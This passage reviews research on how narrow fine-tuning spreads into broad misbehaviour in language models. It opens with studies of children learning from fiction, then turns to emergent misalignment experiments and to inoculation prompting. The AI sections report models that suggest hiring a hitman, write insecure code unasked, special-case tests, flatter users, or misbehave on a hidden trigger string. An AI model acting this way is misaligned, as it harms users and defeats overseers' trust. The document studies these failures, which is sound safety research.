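The preference for realism is sensible, because a solution that works on a spaceship may depend on things that do not exist at home. But children may also transfer less from fantasy because they understand it less well, and a child who has not followed the plot has no solution to transfer. Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, cite an experiment in which children understood a story less well when its illustrations gave animals human traits, even though the words were the same.

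*Do embodiment and fictionality affect young children's learning?* reports an experiment in which preschoolers heard or acted out stories, some with fantastical elements. How much the children learned did not depend on the fantastical content or on how real they thought the stories were.

Fantasy can also teach children things that are false. The University of Toronto's *When kids' books feature animals with human traits* describes another of Ganea's studies, in which children learned fewer facts about animals from books where the animals behaved like people. They also became more likely to attribute human behaviour and emotions to animals. Quarantine should have prevented this. Perhaps it failed because the children knew too little to see the error, since most preschoolers know what cats eat but may not know whether a bear can feel embarrassed.

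### Learning how to behave

A story can change how a child behaves even if she doesn't believe it happened. For example, a tale about a boy and an axe can teach her that adults praise honesty. So evidence that children reject a story's false facts does not show that they ignore how its characters behave.

In *Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models* (1963), Bandura, Ross and Ross had some nursery-school children watch an adult attack an inflatable doll in the same room. A second group watched the attack on film, and a third watched a cartoon-like film in which an adult dressed as a cat attacked the doll on a fantasy set. The experimenters then frustrated the children slightly and left them with toys that included a similar doll. Average aggression scores were 83 after the live attack, 92 after the realistic film and 99 after the cat film, compared with 54 for children who had seen no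 attack. The three groups that had seen an attack did not differ reliably.

The cat's costume and the artificial set gave children plenty of signs that the scene was not real, but did not noticeably reduce their aggression. The result has limited bearing on real violence because such a doll is meant to be knocked over. The children may have learned a game to play with the doll, and many might never have treated another child that way.

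Later experiments used stories meant to improve behaviour. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, asked 268 children aged three to seven to guess the identity of a hidden toy from its sound. The experimenter told each child not to peek and left the room for a minute, but 198 children peeked. When she returned, she read the child a story and then asked whether they had peeked.

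"George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which George's father praises him for confessing, made children significantly more honest than "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Their odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92). "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars come to harm, had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues describe the children who heard the George Washington story as more than three times less likely to lie, but odds are different from likelihood, and the researchers also report that lying fell by only about 18%.

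The researchers attributed the effect to the story's positive message. To test this, they read 60 more children a version in which George lies and his father punishes him. These children were not significantly more honest than those who had heard about the tortoise.

Besides reading the story, the experimenter asked children to be like George Washington, or *not* to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. The successful story therefore came with an example to copy, while the unsuccessful ones came with an example to avoid. For the altered story, Lee and colleagues say that they kept the rest of the procedure the same. If that included the experimenter's original words, she asked children to be like a boy who had just lied, and then to tell the truth. The stories may well differ in their effects, but this experiment cannot separate those effects from the effects of the instructions.

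### Sharing stickers with a raccoon

Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea asked whether moral lessons work better with human characters in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (2018). According to Blad (2017), in *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup*, the researchers divided 96 children aged four to six into three groups. Two groups heard the same story about sharing, one with human characters and the other with humanlike animals, while the third heard a book about seeds. Each child chose ten stickers before the reading and had chances to give some away.

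Children gave more stickers after the story with human characters and fewer after the one with animals. Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* points out that giving also fell in the group that heard about seeds, probably because children were reluctant to give a second time. Compared with that group, the story about people increased sharing and the story about animals had little effect. Among the children who heard about animals, those who thought of the characters as more human shared more.

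Russell and Cain could not reproduce the advantage of human characters. They tested 179 children aged three to seven at rural schools in north-west England. They used the same book about a raccoon who learns to share, a version with a girl called Rachel, and rewrites of both in which the character learns to be less busy instead. The table shows the average number of stickers, out of ten, that children gave before and after the story.

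| Story | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl learns to share | 2.41 | 3.39 | +0.98 |
| Raccoon learns to share | 1.84 | 2.30 | +0.45 |
| Girl is too busy | 2.11 | 2.33 | +0.22 |
| Raccoon is too busy | 1.64 | 2.11 | +0.48 |

Giving increased most after the story in which a girl learns to share, as the original result would predict. But children varied so much that neither the character, the theme nor their combination had a significant effect in the main analysis. The change was about half a sticker larger with the girl than with the raccoon. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.7 to 1.8 stickers. That range is consistent with no advantage or a substantial one, so the experiment weakens the case for human characters but does not refute it.

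Other results also count against a simple rule that children learn morals only from people. Russell and Cain describe an experiment by Yao and Enright in which Chinese children shared more after stories with humanlike animals, whether or not generosity brought the hero a good outcome. Closer identification with a character does not necessarily help, either. Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, found that children shared no more after a personalized book about sharing than after an ordinary one or a book on another subject. The children had taken in the sharing stories, though, since they retold both in more detail than the unrelated one.

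### What crosses over

Children can learn from something they know is pretence. At the end of the sprock experiment, children in the pretend group remembered on 98% of trials that they had only pretended the familiar object was something else, and most had still learned what a sprock was for. Children may therefore use the signs of pretence mainly to set aside the prop's false identity, while still learning from the rest of the game.

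What children learn about the real world from pretend play depends on how realistic it seems to them, which they can judge only by what they already know. This would make younger children easier to mislead, though the evidence is unclear. Sutherland and Friedman began testing whether three-year-olds thought real lorises behave like a puppet loris, but stopped because 8 of 14 failed to answer simple questions about what the puppet had just done. Six of the seven who saw it eat a hat and drive a truck failed at least once, compared with two of the seven who saw plausible behaviour. The researchers suggest that young children may expect pretence to be realistic and have trouble following it when it is not. Children who cannot follow a scene may not learn anything from it, including false information.

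Sutherland and Friedman also suggest that children too young to recognize an implausible event could rely on signs such as laughter. Two-year-olds who saw an adult pretend to write responded to such signs less consistently than three-year-olds did. Even so, young children do not routinely confuse pretence with reality, perhaps because a prop's false identity is the easiest thing to discard, since they can see and taste that the banana is still a banana.

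Children's behaviour depends less clearly on signs of pretence or on realism. In Russell and Cain's experiment, the child's age mattered more than either the characters or the moral. Children aged three to four gave 3.67 stickers after the story, up from 1.82, averaged over all four books, while those aged six to seven gave 2.04, down from 2.40. The youngest may have been responding to a second invitation to share rather than to the story. Lee and colleagues told children to be like George Washington, whereas Russell and Cain gave no such instruction about Rachel or the raccoon. An adult's request to behave like the hero may affect children's behaviour as much as the story itself does.

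## Insecure code, requested and unrequested

The overimitation experiments left open whether a child who copies an unkind adult also becomes unkind. Researchers have measured this kind of spread directly in language models. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can go on to recommend crimes or praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This broad harmful behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Whether it appears under standard tests depends largely on whether the user in the training examples asked for the flaws.

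### Six thousand undisclosed flaws

In the main experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, January 2026). In every example, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, with no warning or explanation. The researchers removed any mention of security from the requests.

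In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The assistant's function also runs `os.chmod(destination, 0o777)`, which lets every account on the computer read, change and run the copy. The user did not ask for this, and a beginner would probably not notice it.

After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In one, a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, and the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and for coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

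These rates depend on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%. The effect therefore appears without that selection, but 20% is a poor estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in general.

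### Three controls

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from the same programming requests answered with secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. Narrow training on code, with no ordinary conversation mixed in, is therefore not enough by itself to damage a model's behaviour elsewhere.

Another model, trained to accept harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests but volunteered harmful answers to innocent ones. If insecure code had simply eroded the model's safety training, the two kinds of model should have behaved alike.

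The remaining control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security flaws and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, so the code itself, including any sinister vocabulary in it, cannot be the whole cause. Tan and colleagues found that these models still learned to write insecure code, and did so about as often as models trained on the original version.

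### Perceived intent

From these controls, Betley and colleagues hypothesized that "the perceived intent of the assistant during finetuning" matters, and not only the content of the messages. The teacher's request explains the insecure code in the same way that the tray explains what the father did.

The researchers observed only that changing the users' messages, while leaving the assistant's code alone, changed how far the misbehaviour spread. The new messages differ from the old ones in two ways, because the user both asks for the flaws and gives a good reason for wanting them. If obedience is enough to make the assistant look innocent, the request alone should prevent the spread. If the purpose matters, a request for flawed code to rob someone should be less effective. The three controls do not distinguish between these possibilities.

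The referees also disagreed about the hypothesis. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee called the teaching control striking and took it as evidence that fine-tuning is, intuitively speaking, "inferring" the motivations that would have produced an output and then strengthening them. Another objected to the anthropomorphism and suggested that the teaching requests may act as "strong contextual anchors" that override the wider generalization, without the model perceiving any deception.

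The researchers replied by pointing to misalignment from other kinds of training data and to features inside models that resemble bad characters. Neither answers the objection, because in neither case did the request vary while the response stayed the same. A later result fits the second referee's view rather well. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version do misbehave when a test question comes in a similar teaching context. There would be no obvious reason for this if training had simply led the model to infer that the assistant was helping a teacher.

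### Number sequences, answer formats and base models

Betley and colleagues also tested whether a model would become misaligned when trained on lists of numbers, which, unlike insecure code, can't hurt anyone. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 examples, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The model became misaligned, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Training on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

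On the intent hypothesis, a preference for 666 is a hint about the character of whoever chose the numbers. But the model was also learning to imitate a version of itself that had been told to be evil, and the numbers may have passed on more of that version's behaviour than their meanings suggest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about earlier experiments in general, since most of them used responses from a model told to give bad ones. They therefore used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for giving bad answers itself. It also became misaligned, so emergent misalignment does not require text from a misaligned author.

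After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, asking it to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, or inside a piece of Python code made misaligned answers more common. The Python version raised the rate in every model that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Resemblance to the training examples must contribute to this, because perceived intent alone does not predict it. The assistant in those examples is equally malicious whether or not the test question calls for Python.

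Betley and colleagues also tested whether emergent misalignment depends on alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and harmless, since a model might need to learn what good behaviour is before it can switch to the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model that had only learned to predict text. It answered every question with code, so they put the questions in a template for a small web application and checked by hand that the misaligned answers contained more than insecure code. The model often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

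The second referee complained that this template looks too much like the training data. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their model in ordinary conversation. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on bad advice produced about as much misalignment as in the standard model. Together, the two results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment occurs only as a reaction against safety training.

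### Which models it affects

The second referee also noted that on the 48 questions fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers responded with much higher figures for GPT-4.1. Replications from 2026 suggest the effect is real but uneven.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure and secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters (weights), and across all 13 models the effect tended to be larger in larger models (r = 0.67).

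In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, however, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) obtained harmful answers from four smaller open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, after training them on insecure code. Their different training settings and ordinary chat prompts may explain the disagreement. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Researchers also disagree about the timing of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before broad misalignment appeared, and they recommend stopping training at that point. Betley and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun, and they doubted that stopping early would be a simple remedy. In both experiments, however, the model learned much of the habit of writing flawed code before it showed misalignment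 elsewhere.

### Persona features

To find out what changes inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

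The team trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o as it read some of its original training text. They then compared how active GPT-4o's features were on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. Finally, they steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model ran. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment.

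The strongest feature, which the researchers call "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features involve sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

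Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the training loss. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the bad characters, because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss, but the same characters also do other bad things. This could also explain the teaching control. A helpful assistant would write insecure code on request, so strengthening the bad characters would barely lower the loss. The model would then behave as if it had inferred a motive, whether or not it had.

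The toxic persona feature can also become more active before the model's behaviour changes. This happened when only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the test. The misalignment is also easy to reverse, as about 35 small training steps on secure code reduced it to 0.1% in an insecure-code model.

### Persona vectors

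A persona vector is also a direction in a model's activations, but researchers find it by starting from a named trait instead of searching through millions of features. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in 2025. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Chen's team gave a model system prompts that told it to be evil or kind and computed the difference between the resulting activations. The team found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors.

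According to InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, steering with the vector for evil makes a model talk about unethical acts, and steering with the one for sycophancy makes it flatter the user. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that adding a controlled amount of the "evil" vector during training makes a model more resistant to harmful training data, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. One plausible reason is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training builds less of it into the weights. Inoculation prompting is meant to do something similar with words.

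### An inferred reason or a shared direction

Both methods help explain why a model fine-tuned on insecure code might also advise someone to kill their spouse, since changing a single direction changes behaviour on many topics. They do not test whether such a direction responds to the reason for the code as well as to its quality, because Wang and colleagues mainly compare good answers with bad ones.

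Nadaf (2026), an independent researcher, comes closer to the necessary test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The paper contrasts two explanations for why bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow task. In the first, the model treats the bad examples as evidence about who is writing and revises its picture of the author. In the second, the spread is a by-product of training, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour.

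Nadaf had an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read identical responses after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, so the differences in its activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Blocking the directions of these differences during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the unmodified model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character.

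The comparison between requested and unrequested code gave mixed results. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Unrequested insecure code would increase that preference more than the teaching version on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on unrequested code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%.

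Nadaf nonetheless favours the first explanation, and suggests that the teaching request explains away the evidence about the author. The first training step gives some support to this, but the finished models do not, because the request failed to protect them. Whatever the first step reveals about intent did not persist in their behaviour.

Li and colleagues doubt that a single direction for misalignment exists. The directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the bad-medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

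Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Prompts that the original model represented as closer to that data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no consistent pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against a general evil persona. That conclusion is too strong, because a persona that appears more readily in familiar contexts would produce the same correlation.

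Resemblance between test questions and training requests also doesn't explain the original control results. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests, so a test question resembles both equally, yet only the insecure dataset makes the model misaligned. The cause must therefore be in the assistant's responses, although resemblance can predict where misalignment will appear once training has produced it.

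*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that training on insecure code also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. When researchers prompted a model trained on insecure code to play various personas, its activations varied along fewer directions than those of the original model or one trained on secure code. What looks like a new, malicious character might therefore be partly a loss of the ability to keep characters apart.

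GPT-4o shows the difference in behaviour that Nadaf's smaller model lacked, so it would be a better model for comparing the toxic persona feature after training on requested and unrequested code.

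## Training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

Models trained on insecure code stayed well behaved on standard tests when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. In October 2025, two research groups turned this control condition into a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on prompts that include an instruction eliciting the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

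Developers start with pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a response that combines something worth learning with something unwanted. They change each x to x′ by adding a request for the unwanted part, and fine-tune the model on (x′, y). After training, the model receives x without the added request. If x′ makes y more likely than x does, the training loss starts lower.

The method is easy to apply because nobody has to rewrite the responses or alter the model's activations. But developers must identify the unwanted trait before they can write a prompt that asks for it. Both groups studied only supervised fine-tuning, although others have since used such prompts in reinforcement learning.

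### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues first tested two easily recognized traits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They had a model rewrite worked answers to short mathematics problems in capitalized Spanish. A model fine-tuned on these answers also answers unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model replied to ordinary chat requests in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training examples contained neither capitalized English nor ordinary Spanish.

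The paper gives exact figures for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the test prompt told it to be helpful and concise, it answered in capitalized English 75% of the time after inoculation against Spanish, and in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time after inoculation against capitals. When the prompt did not mention being concise, capitalized English fell to 35% and ordinary Spanish rose to 100%. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use fewer capitals, which Tan and colleagues could not explain. So inoculation can separate two traits that always occur together in training, but it may also weaken the wanted one.

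### Malice and unpopular tastes

Tan and colleagues next tried a single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code and the second reward hacking. The third, which they wrote themselves, contained harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos or admiration for Soviet-era housing blocks. Models trained on these unpopular tastes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

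The prompt greatly reduced misalignment from all three datasets. Models trained on odd tastes still made unpopular choices unusually often when offered pairs such as *The Godfather* and *Sharknado*, or the smells of roses and sewage. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reduction in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, where a strong prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

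It is puzzling that a prompt about malice helps with answers about recorder solos, which are harmless. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the answers and that the prompt explains it away. They infer this perception from the misalignment and the prompt's success, and have no independent measure of it. A simpler explanation is that people who write in praise of the smell of sewage are often joking or trying to annoy someone. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment involve sarcasm, so training on such answers might strengthen a mocking character without the model attributing malice to anyone.

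How much a training prompt reduces misalignment depends on its wording. With the insecure code, the general prompt about malice and the specific one about subtle errors both worked, but a meaningless string of symbols and the placebo did not. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

The prompt also has to describe when the behaviour occurs. In one dataset, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a special string, and secure code otherwise. The plain prompt about malice did little to prevent models from learning to misbehave whenever the string appeared. A prompt that described the assistant as malicious only when it saw "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it did not identify the string.

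Another experiment suggests that inoculation sometimes depends on a word rather than a reason. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate about 30,000 lists of random numbers. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a copy fine-tuned on these lists. Adding a prompt about loving owls to the training examples prevented the increase, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Hating owls would be a poor explanation for signs of loving them. The researchers suspect that the lists mainly make the word "owl" more prominent, which any prompt that mentions owls can explain.

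### Alice and Bob

A prompt can also inoculate through an association the model has only just learned. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained copies of this model further on German answers, each with a different system prompt, and tested which language each copy used under the Bob prompt.

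A copy trained on German answers with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" later spoke German even as Bob. Copies trained with "You always speak German" or "You are Alice" still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, so that the model had never learned anything about Alice, training with "You are Alice" did not keep German from spreading to Bob.

This is a better control than a placebo because the prompt is identical and only the model's expectations differ. "You are Alice" also gives no reason for speaking German. The prompt works because it leads the model to expect German, so the model learns little from the German answers.

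A second version, in which Alice wrote in capitals and Bob spoke Spanish, was less successful. The researchers trained the model on capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals than a direct instruction to use them. This may be because the model learned the link between Alice and capitals less firmly, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

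### Four flawed datasets

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model can still learn a useful skill from inoculated examples. Each of their four datasets, shown in the table, teaches both a skill and a bad habit. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the habit before training and how well training with that prompt protected against the habit.

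| Skill | Bad habit | Content of an effective training prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Returning the exact output that a visible test expects | The code should work only for that test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | 0.57 |
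| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Being toxic | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a base model, only on cheating solutions, which were functions that simply returned the expected value for the one test in the prompt. After training, a function counted as correct only if it passed that test and two others that the model could not see. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training. The researchers think it learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. Unrelated training prompts, such as an instruction not to use the language C#, worked much less well.

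In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test, so that a model relying on it would do badly. The best training prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the pattern. Stating the pattern worked better than instructing the model to follow it, so a description was enough, as it was with Alice.

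For comparison, the researchers also trained models with ordinary prompts and then tested them with an added instruction to behave well. The best inoculation prompts worked better than this in all four settings.

### Choosing the words

Trying a prompt on the original model takes far less compute than a training run, so the correlations in the table could help developers choose a prompt. But the correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither elicit the habit nor protect against it. Including them raises the correlations without helping developers choose between two relevant prompts.

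Small changes in wording can greatly alter how well a relevant prompt works. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Praise and agreement occurred together in the training answers, but asking the model to praise the user reduced only how often it praised users. It did not reduce agreement, which the researchers wanted to remove.

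Measuring how often a prompt elicits cheating before training can also miss prompts that work. None of the prompts made the Qwen-2 base model cheat before training, yet some protected it well. Similarly, a prompt containing an example of cheating produced no cheating in Mixtral before training but inoculated it effectively. A prompt may make cheating many times more likely but still too rare to appear in a sample. The base model may also have learned to follow the inoculation prompt during training. Comparing the loss on the training responses with and without each prompt would detect the first possibility but not the second.

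### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical account of why elicitation should matter. Let T(M, C) be the strength of a trait in model M in context C. The original model is M₀, the model after inoculated training is M₁, the plain context is C₀, and the context with the inoculation prompt is Cₛ. Let T* be the strength of the trait in the training responses.

The account assumes that training succeeds completely, so that with the inoculation prompt the trained model shows the trait as strongly as the responses do: T(M₁, Cₛ) = T*. In that context, training has changed the trait by T* − T(M₀, Cₛ). Some fraction k of this change carries over to the plain context, which gives

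T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

Suppose the original model scores 20 out of 100 for rudeness in the plain context and the training responses score 80. Ordinary training raises the model's rudeness to 80. If an inoculation prompt already raises it to 70, only 10 points are left to learn. With k at 0.9, 9 of those points carry over to the plain context, where the model's rudeness rises to 29. If the prompt instead raises rudeness to 95, training has to lower it by 15 points, and the model ends up at 6.5 in the plain context, which is politer than before training.

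The same equation applies to the wanted trait, so a good prompt should elicit the unwanted trait without eliciting the wanted one. Wichers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training responses were playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned most of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because requests for playful replies elicit empathetic ones too, which left little empathy to learn.

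k was close to 1 in these tests and somewhat lower for large changes. The researchers estimated it from only one model and two kinds of training response, and they present the equation as a rough guide. The equation has no term for whether the prompt makes the behaviour innocent.

### An excuse or a cause

Inoculation might work because the prompt gives a reason for the response other than bad intent, as the teacher's request seems to. Or it might work because the prompt makes the response less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Tan and colleagues put the second explanation in the summary of the later version of their paper. They also weakened the title's claim from inoculation can suppress traits to inoculation can reduce them.

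"You are a malicious, evil assistant" is one of the most effective training prompts, even though it gives no decent reason for writing insecure code and an assistant that acts on it is hardly innocent. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt must supply an excuse for the behaviour.

An instruction to be malicious can still explain the behaviour away, because explaining away depends on causes rather than blame. If a lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes the sprinklers a less likely cause. Likewise, the instruction is enough to produce malicious answers, so those answers are weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves without it. The instruction may have this effect because it is in the prompt, whether or not it is innocent. This fits the idea of Marks and colleagues that training strengthens characters who would give that response to that prompt, since even a decent assistant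 might obey.

Inoculation without any prompt is harder to explain through obedience. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They attached this adapter to the model and froze it, then trained a second adapter on responses that showed both the wanted and the unwanted trait. After training, they removed the first adapter and kept the second. The model received no instruction to obey and no reason for the behaviour. Averaged across nine experiments, the method still suppressed unwanted traits strongly, though its simplest version also lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. These averages are too uncertain to show which method is better overall.

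Adapters also worked where prompts failed. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on French written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn French without the cipher. The model could not write the cipher on request, so inoculation prompting failed. With an adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no ordinary French words. Prompts also failed to inoculate against hate speech in a model that refused to produce it. The surprise explanation predicts both failures, because a request that the model cannot or will not carry out leaves the response as surprising as before.

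### Measuring the surprise

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in *Shifting the Gradient*, using Qwen2.5-7B and a set of extremely malicious answers, such as advice on breaking down someone's mental resistance. Before training, the average loss per token was 3.70. Prompts that asked for evil lowered it to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83.

Training without an inoculation prompt raised the model's "evil" score to about 92 out of 100. When the researchers randomly chose one of three evil prompts for each training example, the score reached only about 32. With random sentences or neutral instructions in the training prompts, the model kept 97% and 95% of the trait, respectively. The prompts that reduced the loss also protected the model, as the surprise explanation predicts.

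The researchers also tested whether the protection comes from a weaker push along the model's persona vector for evil. With the evil prompts, that push was close to zero at the start of training. But when they removed it entirely in a model trained without prompts, the model became almost exactly as evil, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. The prompts must therefore affect other parts of the update, as expected if a trait involves more than one direction.

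Protection does not require a lower loss either. When the researchers added the evil vector to the activations during training, it protected the model even at strengths that made the loss higher than with no vector. One way to understand this, using the equation from Wichers and colleagues, is that a strong vector makes the model more evil than the training answers. The loss is then high because the answers are too mild, and training on them reduces the trait.

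One member of the project made a similar suggestion about prompts in a comment on the two papers' joint announcement. The team originally theorized that asking for the bad behaviour would keep the model obedient, because its responses would match its instructions. The commenter came to think that inoculation works by making the model behave *worse* than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a cheating persona. One reason was that inoculating honest data did little damage, even though those examples show the assistant ignoring an instruction to misbehave. The models performed their tasks about as well as before, but with the Reddit data they became worse at following other instructions.

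### Protection from a fixed phrase

Part of the protection comes from repeating the prompt, regardless of its meaning. If every training example contains the same phrase, the model may learn to show the trained traits only when that phrase is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. In seven experimental settings, they found that even arbitrary training prompts can prevent traits from spreading to other contexts, and that ordinary inoculation prompts can suppress the wanted trait in this way. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next can bring back the wanted trait, along with some of the unwanted one.

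Grant and colleagues found that arbitrary prompts offered little protection, but their results also show that repetition matters. A model trained on sycophantic answers reached a sycophancy score of 94 without an inoculation prompt, 41 with three prompts in rotation, and 6 on average with a single fixed prompt. If only the meaning mattered, three prompts asking for the same thing should protect about as well as one. Fixed prompts also did more than rotating ones to stop a model from learning the harmless habit of writing in capitals.

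In the equation, conditionalization lowers k. This protects against the unwanted trait whatever the prompt means, but it reduces learning of the wanted trait just as much. Experiments that measure only the unwanted trait will therefore tend to overrate inoculation. The share of the protection that comes from conditionalization varies between experiments, and nobody has found a general way to separate it from the rest.

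### Inoculating only some of the examples

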